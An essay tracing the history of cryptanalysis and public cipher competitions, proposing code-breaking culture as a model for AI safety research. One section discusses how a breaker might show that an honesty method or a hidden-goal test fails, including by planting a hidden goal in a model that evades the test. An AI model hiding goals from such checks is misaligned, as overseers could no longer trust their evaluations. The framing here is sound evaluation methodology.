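# Rewarding people who break things: cryptanalysis and security research as models for AI safety

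## What it means to break a cipher

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat ciphers, signatures and other cryptographic schemes. It is an unusual research field because people make their names in it by showing that other people's work fails. A cryptographer publishes a design, other cryptographers attack it, and users trust it to the extent that the attacks fail. Computer security researchers treat software and networks in much the same way. Some AI safety researchers would like their own field to work like this, since they also have to judge whether a protective measure will hold up under pressure that its inventor did not foresee. Whether that is possible depends a good deal on what cryptographers mean by a "break", which is more technical than the everyday meaning.

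A cipher is a method for turning a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext) and back. A key is the secret, usually a string of random bits, that the cipher needs to do this. A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody should be able to find two files with the same fingerprint. A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a message and a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key to confirm who signed the message and that nobody has altered it.

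### The attacker knows the design

For most of the last two thousand years, people who wanted to send secret messages kept the method itself secret (Rosulek, *The Joy of Cryptography*, 2021). This takes a lot of work, because users have to invent a new method once an enemy learns the old one, and a large group needs a separate method for every pair of members who want privacy from the rest.

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, set out six requirements for a military cipher. Several have aged, such as compatibility with the telegraph, but the second became a founding rule of the field. It requires that the system not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the same idea as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023)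 gives the modern reading, which is that security must lie in the choice of key alone. If a key leaks, its owner picks a new one and keeps the cipher.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should plan as if they had published their design, though they don't have to publish it. But a designer who has planned this way loses little by publishing, and publishing allows strangers to attack the design.

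### Security as a game

A security definition covers more than what the attacker knows. Katz and Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* gives the general form, in which a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The definition specifies what the attacker may do and what counts as success, but it leaves the attacker's strategy open because nobody can list in advance everything a clever opponent might try.

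Filling in this template is hard. Cryptographers consider encryption secure if an attacker cannot compute any function of the plaintext from the ciphertext. Katz and Lindell have asked many students for a definition, and they report that weaker answers often come in the same order. The first is that no attacker can find the key, but a "cipher" that ignores its key and outputs the message unencrypted would pass. The second is that no attacker can recover the whole message, which would allow a scheme that exposes 90% of an employment contract, possibly including the salary. The third is that no attacker can learn any single character, but a scheme could then still reveal whether the salary is above $100,000. Banning leaks of "meaningful" information would require people to agree on what is meaningful, which varies by application.

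That condition is awkward to work with directly, so cryptographers usually replace it with a game that they know to be equivalent. They call it indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. *Why IND-CPA implies randomized encryption* describes versions for public-key and for shared-key encryption. With a shared key, the game between an attacker and a referee (the "challenger") goes like this:

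1. The challenger picks a random key and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker may send the challenger any messages at all and receive their encryptions. This option stays open throughout the game.
3. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, M0 and M1, and submits both.
4. The challenger flips a coin, encrypts M0 or M1 accordingly, and returns the ciphertext.
5. The attacker guesses which of the two messages it contains.

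Someone who guesses blindly wins half the time, so a single win means nothing. What matters is the attacker's advantage, which is the distance between the probability of winning and one half:

advantage = |Pr[attacker wins] − 1/2|

A scheme passes if every attacker with a feasible amount of computing time has a negligible advantage.

A deterministic cipher always produces the same ciphertext from the same message and key. To attack one, the attacker asks for the encryption of M0 in step 2, then submits M0 and a different message, M1, in step 3. The attacker compares the challenge ciphertext with the earlier encryption of M0. If they match, the challenger encrypted M0, and if they differ, the challenger encrypted M1. (M1 cannot produce the same ciphertext as M0, or the legitimate recipient would be unable to decrypt it.) The attacker wins every time, which is the largest possible advantage,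 1/2, without learning anything about the key. The attack does not depend on the cipher's inner workings, so it works against every deterministic cipher.

The weakness also matters outside the game. *Formal Models for Cryptography* gives the example of a user who only ever sends "Yes" or "No": an eavesdropper who can obtain the encryption of "Yes" can read every reply. LibreTexts' *Limits of Deterministic Encryption* compares encryption to sealed envelopes, where an onlooker should not be able to tell that two envelopes contain the same text. Designers can fix the weakness by making something change with every encryption, such as by mixing in fresh random bits, adding a number they never reuse, or updating the key after each message.

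Breaking a cipher always means breaking a particular claim about its security. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher in use worldwide, is deterministic, so an attacker can win this game if someone applies AES directly to messages. Cryptographers don't consider it broken, because AES is a block cipher, which scrambles blocks of fixed size and is meant to be built into larger randomised schemes. They hold block ciphers to a different definition of security, in which the attacker tries to tell the cipher's outputs from those of a randomly chosen shuffling of all possible blocks.

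Real eavesdroppers can seldom choose the messages that get encrypted, so it is fair to ask why a definition of security should let the attacker do so. In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Rogaway (2004) defends this assumption for block ciphers, mostly on the grounds that it works. He argues that good ciphers seem able to withstand such an attacker, that the assumption leads to simple constructions with sound proofs, and that weaker, more realistic definitions have not proved as useful.

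### Bits of security, and breaks that nobody can run

An attacker with unlimited time can defeat almost any cipher by trying every key. (The exception is the one-time pad, which needs a key as long as the message.) A definition of breaking a cipher therefore has to limit the attacker's effort, which cryptographers measure in bits. According to the *security strength* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, a scheme has N bits of security if breaking it takes 2^N operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. In practice, N refers to the best known attack.

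Rosulek converts such numbers into money at 2018 cloud-computing prices. Running 2^55 processor cycles costs about $100, 2^75 about $130 million, and 2^92 about $20 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the United States. He suggests that 2^128 cycles would take a billion human civilisations' worth of effort.

The designer of a cipher with a 128-bit key implicitly claims that no attack is faster than brute force, which takes 2^128 steps. Any faster attack refutes that claim, even if it is impractical. In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Schneier gives an attack requiring 2^110 encryptions as an example of a break, and adds that a break may also require unrealistic amounts of chosen text or storage. He calls this a "certificational weakness", meaning evidence that the cipher does not perform as advertised.

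AES itself has suffered a break of this kind. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) presented the first method for recovering the key of full AES-128 faster than brute force, at about 2^126.1 steps. The paper's attacks are about 3 to 5 times faster than brute force, depending on the key length, and the AES-128 attack also needs the victim to decrypt some 2^88 blocks of the attacker's choosing. The researchers wrote that their results do not threaten the practical use of AES in any way.

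Such results deserve to be taken seriously for two reasons. First, the claim was wrong, and a field that lets small errors in its claims stand will have trouble noticing large ones. Second, attacks tend to improve. Most ciphers repeat a scrambling step, called a round, and Schneier observes that most breaks begin on versions with fewer rounds and reach the full cipher later, sometimes after years. Before 2011, the best comparable attacks on AES-128 covered 7 of its 10 rounds. The security margin is the gap between the strength that designers build in and the strength that the best known attack can defeat. A theoretical break lets users see this margin shrink while they still have time to switch. For AES-128 the warning was faint, since the loss was about two bits out of 128.

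### Showing insecurity and showing security

Anyone can verify a practical break without trusting the person who found it. In 2017 researchers found the first collision in SHA-1, a widely used hash function, which means they found two different inputs that produce the same output. The search took about 2^63 evaluations of the function, which would have cost $560,000 at Amazon's normal prices, according to a press estimate that Rosulek quotes. To check the result, anyone can run SHA-1 on both inputs and compare the outputs. Theoretical breaks are harder to check. Nobody can run 2^126 steps, so other cryptographers have to check the reasoning, with help from experiments on the parts of the attack small enough to execute. Bogdanov and colleagues report that they verified their attacks in practice "to a large extent".

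Showing that a scheme is secure is harder, because security is a claim about every attack within the rules, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Rosulek warns his students that "You can't demonstrate security by example". Bernstein (2023) argues in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* that estimates of strength have a similar problem, since the known attacks on a scheme may be much less effective than the best possible ones. Better attacks have often pushed a scheme from above its security target to below it.

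Failed attacks are some evidence that a cipher is secure. How strong that evidence is depends on who tried, for how long, and what they stood to gain. A designer's own failure to break a design is very weak evidence, as Schneier remarked in 1998. The need for stronger evidence explains much of the culture of cryptography. Before relying on a scheme, users need skilled people to have tried seriously to break it, and skilled people are unlikely to spend months trying unless success brings them some credit.

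### What a proof adds

Rogaway writes that before 1982, the only reason to trust a scheme was that smart people had failed to find an attack. That year, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a precise definition of message privacy, an encryption scheme, and a proof that the scheme met the definition if a certain mathematical assumption held. In this kind of proof, called a reduction, the prover shows how to turn any successful attack on the scheme into a way to solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. If the problem really is hard, no attack can succeed, including attacks that nobody has imagined.

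Damgård's *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography* explains how to quantify the security a reduction guarantees. Suppose an attack that takes time T yields a solution to the hard problem in time f(T). If f(T) is about equal to T, the reduction is tight, and a problem that takes 2^80 operations to solve gives a scheme that also takes about 2^80 to break. If f(T) is T², the same problem guarantees only 2^40, because 2^40 squared is 2^80. The designer then needs larger keys for the proof to guarantee a useful level of security.

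Damgård argues that even a loose reduction is worth having. His example is Daniel Bleichenbacher's attack on an early version of PKCS#1, a standard for encrypting with the RSA public-key system. The attack used information leaked through the decrypting software's error messages, without solving the mathematical problem behind RSA. A reduction from that problem to the security of the standard, in a model that allowed for this kind of attack, would have ruled out any attack that avoided solving the problem.

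Reductions have two limits. They assume that the underlying problems are hard, which nobody knows how to prove, and they hold only for the definition and model that the prover chose. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes that had valid proofs but failed on smart cards, because an attacker could work out the key by measuring the card's power consumption, which the definition had not included among the things an attacker sees. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes a similar failure in Bluetooth. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of security for one of its pairing modes, and nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. Lindell's proof covered an idealized version of the protocol, in which the devices' final check used both coordinates of certain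 points on a curve, while real devices checked only one.

Cryptographers disagree about how much proofs lower the risk in practice. Damgård argues that designers should always aim for a reduction, because design errors usually turn out to be ways around the hard problem. Bernstein objects that Damgård supports "usually" with only isolated anecdotes. He also criticizes the other side, noting that a survey of failures among "provably secure" systems did not count failures among other systems. The claim that definitions help people find attacks is more modest and seems better supported. When the US National Security Agency released a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages at once, Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and another team broke it independently. Rogaway attributes his success to having a definition of the goal, which made the flaw fairly obvious. Privacy researchers later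 developed their own definition, differential privacy, after a series of broken schemes.

### Two claims about AI systems

An alignment method is a technique for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, or for revealing when it does not. Suppose a developer claims that "this training makes the model honest". A single false answer probably doesn't break this claim, because an honest model can be mistaken. The breaker would have to show that the model gave an answer at odds with its own information. The developer and the breaker would have to agree on how to establish that, whether one lie in a million answers is enough, and whether the breaker may pick the questions. Now suppose the developer claims that "this test finds hidden goals". A breaker could present a model that has a hidden goal and passes the test. But the surest way to know that the model has the goal is to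 plant it, and the developer can reply that the test works only on goals that arise on their own in training. It is also unclear whether the adversary is the person who built the model or the model itself. Neither claim yet specifies the adversary's power and what counts as a break, as Katz and Lindell require. Could a developer and a breaker agree on both without repeating the students' first mistake, a definition that a worthless scheme can satisfy?

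## How breaking ciphers became a career, 1974 to 1998

Until the 1970s, most people who broke ciphers for a living worked for governments and could not publish their results. Martin Hellman recalls in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002) that most of his colleagues at Stanford University told him he was crazy to take up cryptography. They doubted that he could discover anything new, because the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had spent decades and a huge budget on the subject. They also expected the government to classify anything good that he did discover. To build a field of their own, academics needed ciphers to attack that were public and that people cared about, and the US government supplied the first one.

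### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973, and again in 1974, the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for a cipher to protect computer data. IBM submitted one, and in November 1976 the bureau approved it as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. It encrypts blocks of 64 bits in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. The bureau published the whole algorithm but not all the reasoning behind it, so outsiders did not know how the designers had chosen the S-boxes, the small lookup tables that do much of the scrambling.

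Hellman and his colleague Whitfield Diffie objected that the key was too short. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion. In 1977 they described a machine that could try them all in about 20 hours, using a million chips that each tested a million keys per second. They put its cost at $20 million, which a government could afford. But Diffie recalls in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (1988) that manufacturers were already preparing to support the standard, and that many people saw the criticism as an attempt to disrupt it to benefit the pair's own work.

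Some critics also suspected that NSA had hidden a weakness in the S-boxes. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes and protect the cipher against every attack except brute force. It also tried to get the key shortened from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56. The critics were therefore right to worry about the key, but as far as anyone can tell, NSA had not weakened the S-boxes.

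### Merkle's wagers

Academics designed the next targets. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Diffie and Hellman proposed the idea in the mid-1970s but did not have a full scheme. Ralph Merkle had come up with a similar idea as a student at Berkeley, where he dropped a course because his professor could not understand his proposal. Merkle and Hellman then built a scheme on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers from a given list, called weights, add up to a given total.

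Nobody knew a fast method that worked on every such list. Odlyzko, in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, describes a shortcut that splits the list in half and looks for subtotals that match, but with 100 weights even this takes about 2^50 steps. The problem is easy, however, if each weight is larger than all the smaller ones put together. Merkle's idea was to start with an easy list and disguise it. A toy version with four weights works like this:

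1. The owner picks an easy secret list (2, 5, 9, 20), a modulus larger than its sum (41), and a multiplier (15).
2. She multiplies each weight by 15 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 41. The results, 30, 34, 12 and 13, are her public key.
3. To send her the bits 1011, someone adds the first, third and fourth public weights and transmits the total, 55.
4. The owner reverses the disguise by multiplying 55 by 11 and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 41, which is 31. (She uses 11 because 11 × 15 = 165, which leaves a remainder of 1.)
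5. She solves the easy problem. The total of 31 must include 20, since the other weights add up to only 16. That leaves 11, which must include 9, and then 2. She has used the first, third and fourth weights, so the message is 1011.

Real keys had about 100 weights in shuffled order. Odlyzko estimated that the scheme could run more than 100 times faster than RSA, its main rival. Merkle was confident enough to post a note at his office offering $100 to anyone who could break it.

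Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, won the money in the spring of 1982. He exploited a pattern that the disguise leaves in the public weights. When the owner multiplies a public weight by 11, she gets a multiple of 41 plus the secret weight: 30 × 11 = 8 × 41 + 2, and 34 × 11 = 9 × 41 + 5. Because the secret weights are small, the fractions 8/30 (about 0.267) and 9/34 (about 0.265) are both very close to 11/41 (about 0.268). The attacker knows only the denominators, 30 and 34, but can look for numerators that make the fractions almost equal. With weights of realistic size, fractions this close are so rare that about five weights are usually enough to determine the answer. Shamir noticed that Hendrik Lenstra's new theorem on finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities made this search feasible.

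The attacker does not need the owner's numbers. In the toy example, 15 and 56 work as well as 11 and 41, because 15/56 is also about 0.268. Multiplying the public weights by 15 and dividing by 56 leaves remainders of 2, 6, 12 and 27, another easy list. The same operation turns the transmitted total of 55 into 41, which is 2 + 12 + 27, so the attacker reads 1011.

Shamir found a fast way to solve only the disguised easy cases of the knapsack problem that Merkle and Hellman used in their cipher. *Scientific American* reported that he had found a fast way to solve the knapsack problem in general, a claim Lenstra called inaccurate in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*. Merkle and Hellman had not proved that an attacker would have to solve the hard cases, so the difficulty of the general problem did not guarantee their users' security.

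Gustavus Simmons, another cryptographer, at first thought he could avoid the attack by choosing the multiplier and modulus more carefully, but he soon learned that Shamir's approach extended to a much larger class of knapsacks. At the Crypto '82 conference, Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, accepted a challenge on the first night and left his Apple II computer working on it. Diffie, who chaired the session, describes how someone copied the computer's answer onto a transparency and laid it beside the solution from a sealed envelope, and the two matched. Merkle was absent, so Hellman gave a concession speech for both of them.

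Merkle then offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a version that repeats the disguise several times with different numbers. Ernie Brickell collected the prize in 1984, after breaking a system with 40 layers of disguise and 100 weights in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer. His main tool was lattice reduction, a method for finding short vectors in a lattice. A lattice is the set of points you can reach by adding and subtracting a few starting vectors.

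A related attack by Jeffrey Lagarias and Odlyzko shows why short vectors are useful. To read the toy message, an attacker writes down five vectors: (1, 0, 0, 0, −30), (0, 1, 0, 0, −34), (0, 0, 1, 0, −12), (0, 0, 0, 1, −13) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 55). Adding the first, third, fourth and fifth gives (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), whose first four entries are the message. Most other combinations contain a large number, so the vector with the message is unusually short. This attack needs weights that are large compared with how many there are, but it does not depend on how the owner built the list. Brickell used lattice reduction on the public weights to find relationships that had survived all 40 layers.

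The winners gained more in reputation than in money. *Secret math code cracked, posing a problem anew* (Dembart, 1982), a newspaper report on Shamir's break, quotes Adleman on such prizes: "It's not the money; it's like getting the ear of a bull." Merkle, the loser, also kept his standing. He told the reporter that he was "quite impressed", and six years later Diffie still called him "possibly the single most inventive character in the public-key saga". Fewer designers might have invited attacks if losing had ruined them.

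### The RSA-129 challenge

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed RSA by attacking their own proposals. For several months Rivest proposed schemes and Adleman attacked them, while Shamir did both, until one survived in May 1977. An RSA public key includes the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor that product can decrypt the messages.

That August, Martin Gardner described RSA in his *Scientific American* column and printed a challenge. The inventors had encrypted a message using a 129-digit product of two primes, later known as RSA-129, and offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt it. According to Cook's *Looking back at Martin Gardner's RSA article*, Gardner quoted Rivest's estimate that factoring the product of two 63-digit primes would take about 40 quadrillion years.

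Nobody decrypted the message until April 1994. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, describes the computation, and its title is the decrypted message. About 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries lent computer time for eight months, and their machines executed some 2^57 instructions.

The group used the quadratic sieve, which looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target. To factor 91, for example, one can use 10 and 3, since 10² = 100 and 3² = 9 both leave a remainder of 9. Their difference, 7, is a factor of 91. Nobody can find such a pair directly for a large target, but many computers can separately collect partial results that someone later combines into a pair, so the work was easy to spread across the internet. The group gave the $100 to the Free Software Foundation, according to Willamette University's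 *Factoring Challenge Conquered*.

RSA itself survived, because factoring was the attack its inventors had planned for, and users could choose longer keys. Rivest's estimate was wrong because he had based it on the factoring methods and computers of 1977, and both improved greatly. The public could see this progress because the challenge used a specific number that anyone could try to factor.

### Tracing a difference through DES

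DES was harder to break than the knapsacks. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Shamir published the first attack on all 16 rounds that was faster than trying every key. Their technique, which they called differential cryptanalysis, tracks how the difference between two messages changes as they pass through the cipher. The difference is the XOR of the two messages, a string of bits with a 1 wherever they disagree.

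Suppose a toy cipher uses a lookup table that replaces the numbers 0 to 7 with 0, 5, 1, 4, 2, 6, 7 and 3, in that order. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker picks two messages with a known difference and obtains the encryption of both.
2. The cipher mixes in the key by flipping certain bits of each message. It flips the same bits in both, so the difference stays the same. The attacker doesn't know either value at this point but still knows how they differ.
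3. The cipher applies the lookup table. If the two inputs differ by 1 (as 0 and 1 do, or 2 and 3), the outputs differ by 5 half the time and by 4 the other half. The attacker bets on 5.
4. The cipher moves the bits to new positions, which are public, and the next round begins. The attacker works out where the difference has gone and makes another bet.
5. If each round requires one such bet, all the bets over ten rounds succeed for about one pair in 2^10, or 1,024. That is rare, but for most other differences it would be far rarer.
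6. The attacker collects many pairs and guesses part of the last round's key. For each guess, the attacker undoes the last round and counts how often the predicted difference appears. The correct guess makes it appear unusually often.

For DES the odds are much worse than in this toy example. Biham and Shamir's attack needs about 2^47 chosen plaintexts, so the victim would have to encrypt roughly a thousand terabytes of text selected by the attacker. Cryptographers counted the attack as a break even though it was impractical for reading anyone's messages.

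DES had held up well because its designers already knew about this kind of attack in 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. They then kept the technique secret at NSA's request. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher at IBM, revealed all this in 1994. Academics therefore needed about 16 years to rediscover what IBM and NSA already knew, but their rediscovery let everyone else test their ciphers against the attack.

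Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis, published in 1993, follows single bits instead of differences. For six of the eight inputs in the toy table, the output is 4 or more if the input is odd and below 4 if it is even. One bit of the input therefore matches one bit of the output with probability 3/4, rather than the 1/2 expected by chance. An attacker can chain such links across rounds, although the bias, or gap from 1/2, shrinks at each step. The key can reverse the bias but cannot remove it, so the direction of the bias reveals information about the key. The number of messages needed is inversely proportional to the square of the bias, so a bias ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many messages.

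Matsui's attack on DES needed about 2^43 known plaintexts, which are messages the attacker sees alongside their encryptions but doesn't have to choose. That made its requirement weaker than Biham and Shamir's. Matsui carried out the attack in an experiment in 1994.

Researchers had already used both techniques against FEAL, a fast Japanese cipher from 1987. In his self-study course, Schneier identifies a paper by Sean Murphy, who broke a four-round version of FEAL with just 20 chosen plaintexts, as the first on differential attacks. Matsui and a colleague attacked FEAL in 1992, a year before Matsui's paper on DES. Weak ciphers are useful for developing attacks because researchers can run the whole attack with little computation, check their estimates of the odds, and correct them. They have few chances to do this when an attack needs 2^47 messages.

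In practice, the short key was a bigger problem for DES than either technique. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, unveiled a $220,000 machine that found a DES key by brute force in four and a half days on average, testing about 90 billion keys a second. The machine showed that 56 bits was too few, as Diffie and Hellman had argued 21 years earlier, though it did not break DES in the technical sense, since a 56-bit key can provide at most 56 bits of security.

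Schneier (1999) points out in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that cryptographers already knew this. To him, the news was how long the government had denied it. A month before the announcement, a senior US Justice Department official had dismissed the idea that the FBI could crack such codes, noting that one message had taken 14,000 computers four months. Bernstein (2024) argues in *Cryptographic competitions* that such denials helped delay the move to stronger ciphers for decades. Opponents evidently found a working machine much harder to dismiss than a sound argument that a cipher was too weak.

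### Breaking as a qualification

By the late 1990s the field had an informal entry requirement. Bruce Schneier, who ran a small cryptography consultancy, described it in "Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer", in the October issue of his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier 1998). He wrote that he saw about two new amateur designs every week, and that the few people able to judge them had better things to do. They looked at ciphers that were designed by respected cryptographers, widely used, or published in the academic literature.

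Most conferences rejected cipher designs by unknown people that came without extensive analysis, but most accepted breaks. Schneier therefore advised newcomers to start with ciphers that others had already broken, then break something new, publish it, and repeat. No one would take their own designs seriously until they had done this.

One reason for the rule is that it helps specialists decide whose work to spend time on. A published break shows that its author has a relevant skill, because other specialists can check it. Schneier also believed that breaking ciphers makes people better designers. His team spent over 1,000 hours attacking simplified versions of Twofish, its entry in the competition to replace DES, and he doubted that they could have done so without experience breaking other people's ciphers.

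Government codebreakers seem to have held similar views. A reader's comment under Schneier's later post *Schneier's Law* quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, on a conversation with Brian Snow, a senior NSA cryptographer. Snow told him he would never trust an algorithm from someone who had not first spent a lot of time cracking codes. Zimmermann said almost nobody in commercial cryptography had done that, and Snow agreed and said it made NSA's job much easier.

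Schneier's self-study course was meant to help people qualify. He knew of no textbook on cryptanalysis and thought any book of techniques would soon be out of date, so he arranged published ciphers and their breaks in rough order of difficulty. Students start with weakened ciphers, such as DES with four rounds, and move on to FEAL, which he says almost every modern attack can break. He tells them to spend at least a week looking for a break in each cipher, skim the published solution, and then try for at least three more days. He warns that students who cannot break any of the ciphers should probably choose another career.

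The course depends on a large stock of failed designs whose breaks are known. One exercise is MacGuffin, a cipher Schneier designed with Matt Blaze, and its break appeared in the same conference proceedings as the design. Students can also make progress in small steps, since a break of a cipher with fewer rounds is often publishable. Otherwise, a young researcher could attack a strong cipher for years and have nothing to publish.

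Most of this evidence about prestige comes from successful cryptographers describing their own field, and Schneier's firm sold the kind of analysis he recommended. The careers do fit the description, though. Shamir remained at the centre of the field for decades as both a designer and a breaker. Xiaoyun Wang, a Chinese mathematician, became internationally known in 2004 when she and her colleagues announced collisions in MD5, then a widely used hash function.

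### What an unclaimed prize shows

Because breaks carried such weight, companies began to offer prizes for breaking their products and to advertise the lack of winners as proof of security. Two months after his memo, Schneier (1998) wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that these contests were "a terrible way to demonstrate security". Ben Rothke, another security writer, had published a similar criticism the month before.

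Schneier's best example is FEAL. In the mid-1980s its designers published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to recover the text. Nobody won, even though cryptographers broke the cipher repeatedly. Contestants had only the encrypted file to work from, but differential cryptanalysis requires encryptions of messages the attacker chooses. A researcher could therefore show that FEAL was badly flawed and still have no way to claim the prize.

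Schneier also objected that nobody knows how much work an unclaimed prize represents. Ten people may have spent 100 hours each, but they may all have tried the same thing, or none of them may have been competent. Prizes are also usually too small to attract good people. At $125 an hour, which he considered a conservative rate, $10,000 pays for two weeks of work, and an entrant who finds nothing or comes second gets nothing. A cryptanalyst would do better to take paid work or attack something that would make a good paper.

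Merkle's wager avoided the first of these problems because he had published the scheme in full, but it still went unclaimed for nearly six years while the scheme was insecure. RSA was sound, and the $100 prize for RSA-129 went unclaimed for almost 17 years. In 1981 both offers were still open, so nobody could have used that to tell which scheme was secure. Expert opinion was a better guide. Odlyzko reports that specialists had been suspicious of knapsack schemes from the beginning, partly because researchers kept finding variants that looked attractive but turned out to be weak.

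Paid reviews can mislead in the same way. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (1999), Schneier describes an untrained client who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke the first version in a day, the second in two days, and then the third. The fourth survived the 40 hours that the contract allowed, and the client went away happy. Schneier thought him in some ways worse off, because he now had a cipher without obvious flaws and a written analysis to show to buyers. Unless the cipher ended up in an important product, no expert was likely to look at it again. Schneier thought most good systems became good through repeated breaking and fixing, but he complained that in this case the process had stopped after 40 hours.

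Bruce Schneier criticized most cipher-cracking contests but made an exception for those that draw attention to problems researchers already care about, such as RSA's factoring challenges. His own team published the full design of its Twofish cipher and offered $10,000 for the best attack by an outsider. The team did not require a particular result in advance, so a partial or impractical attack could win.

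## Public competitions and how often their survivors were broken, 1997 to 2023

Schneier's client gained false confidence because the experts stopped attacking his cipher after 40 hours. Public competitions are meant to keep experts attacking for years. In January 1997 NIST announced the contest to replace DES, which Twofish entered, and later contests copied its format. These contests also gave the field its first large set of schemes that many experts attacked under the same rules over the same period, so we can check how much a scheme's survival means.

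### How a contest runs

The contest to replace DES went roughly as follows, according to Cryptographic competitions' *AES*, a page on a website that the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein maintains:

1. NIST held a workshop on the rules in April 1997 and published its call in September. Entries had to be block ciphers that handled blocks of 128 bits and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. NIST named security as the most important factor, and said it would consider any attack showing that a cipher was weaker than its designers claimed.
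2. Designers submitted their ciphers by June 1998. In August NIST presented 15 candidates and asked the public to comment.
3. Over the following months anyone could publish attacks, and cryptographers discussed the results at a conference in March 1999.
4. In August 1999 NIST cut the list to five. By NIST's own account, it relied on the analyses and comments it had received.
5. The five finalists went through another round of attacks and another conference. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became AES.

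The people best able to attack an entry had often submitted one of their own. Biham helped design Serpent, Coppersmith worked on MARS, and Rivest worked on RC6. Eliminating a rival improved their own chances, and they could also publish the break. An article about Twofish in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, compared the competition to a "cryptographic demolition derby". Schwabe (2025), in *Some lessons learned from NIST PQC*, quotes a later description by Schneier: "we all spend a few years beating on each other's submissions". By Bernstein's count, cryptographers publicly broke five of the 15 AES candidates within 12 months.

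This format avoids most of Schneier's objections to prize contests. Attackers have the full design instead of a single encrypted file. A partial or impractical attack counts against an entry, and someone who finds only the second-best attack can still publish it.

### How the MD5 and SHA-1 breaks led to SHA-3

NIST held its next contest because two widely used hash functions had turned out to be weak. MD5, which Rivest published in 1992, produces 128-bit fingerprints. Anyone can expect to find a collision in such a function after hashing about 2^64 files, because that many files form about 2^127 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^128. Rivest conjectured that there was no faster way to find one in MD5.

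Cryptanalysts warned that they expected their techniques to produce MD5 collisions, but nobody published one until Xiaoyun Wang's team did in 2004. Others extended the attack until they could forge the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. In 2012 it emerged that malware called Flame had been exploiting MD5 collisions since at least 2010. Flame used a variant of the attack that was not publicly known, and a researcher who studied it thought its makers might have developed their attack before the academics developed theirs. MD5 was insecure throughout the 12 years before anyone published a collision, and Bernstein stresses that well-funded attackers could have known this long before everyone else.

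Wang and colleagues also found an attack on SHA-1, a US government standard. *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition* (Chang, Perlner and colleagues, 2012) gives this attack and its extensions as the reason for the new contest. NIST held workshops on hash functions in 2005 and 2006 and opened the contest in November 2007. The attack on SHA-1 was theoretical, and nobody produced an actual collision until 2017. NIST had chosen SHA-3 years earlier, so the theoretical attack had given the early warning cryptographers hope for.

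About 200 cryptographers submitted 64 hash functions to the SHA-3 competition, and NIST accepted 51. It cut the list to 14 in July 2009 and to five in December 2010, and chose Keccak in October 2012. TU Graz ran a public website, *The SHA-3 Zoo*, that listed the best attack known against each candidate.

No known attack threatened the practical use of any of the five finalists, but NIST did not regard them as equally safe. Chang and colleagues estimated each finalist's security margin from the number of rounds that attackers had defeated. Keccak and BLAKE had very large margins. Grøstl and JH had the smallest, and NIST would have seriously considered adding rounds before choosing either. Cryptanalysts had studied BLAKE, Grøstl and Skein in depth, Keccak somewhat less, and JH relatively little, so the lack of a serious attack was weaker evidence of JH's security than of Skein's.

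### The post-quantum contest

The largest contest began in December 2016, when NIST asked for replacements for existing public-key systems that would resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Nobody has built a large quantum computer yet, but one could quickly factor big numbers and solve the other problems that protect most public-key systems.

*Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) describes the three security definitions NIST gave entrants. For general-purpose encryption, the attacker played the IND-CPA guessing game but could also ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the one in question. For keys used only once, security in the ordinary IND-CPA game was enough. For signatures, an attacker who could get any messages signed still had to be unable to forge a signature on a new message. In every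 case, breaking the scheme had to take at least as much computation as finding an AES-128 key by brute force, which NIST put at about 2^143 elementary logic operations on an ordinary computer.

Designers submitted 82 schemes by the deadline of 30 November 2017, and NIST accepted 69. It chose 26 for the second round in January 2019 and 15 for the third in July 2020. Two years later it selected four for standardisation and kept four more under review.

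| Contest | Accepted | After round one | After round two | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
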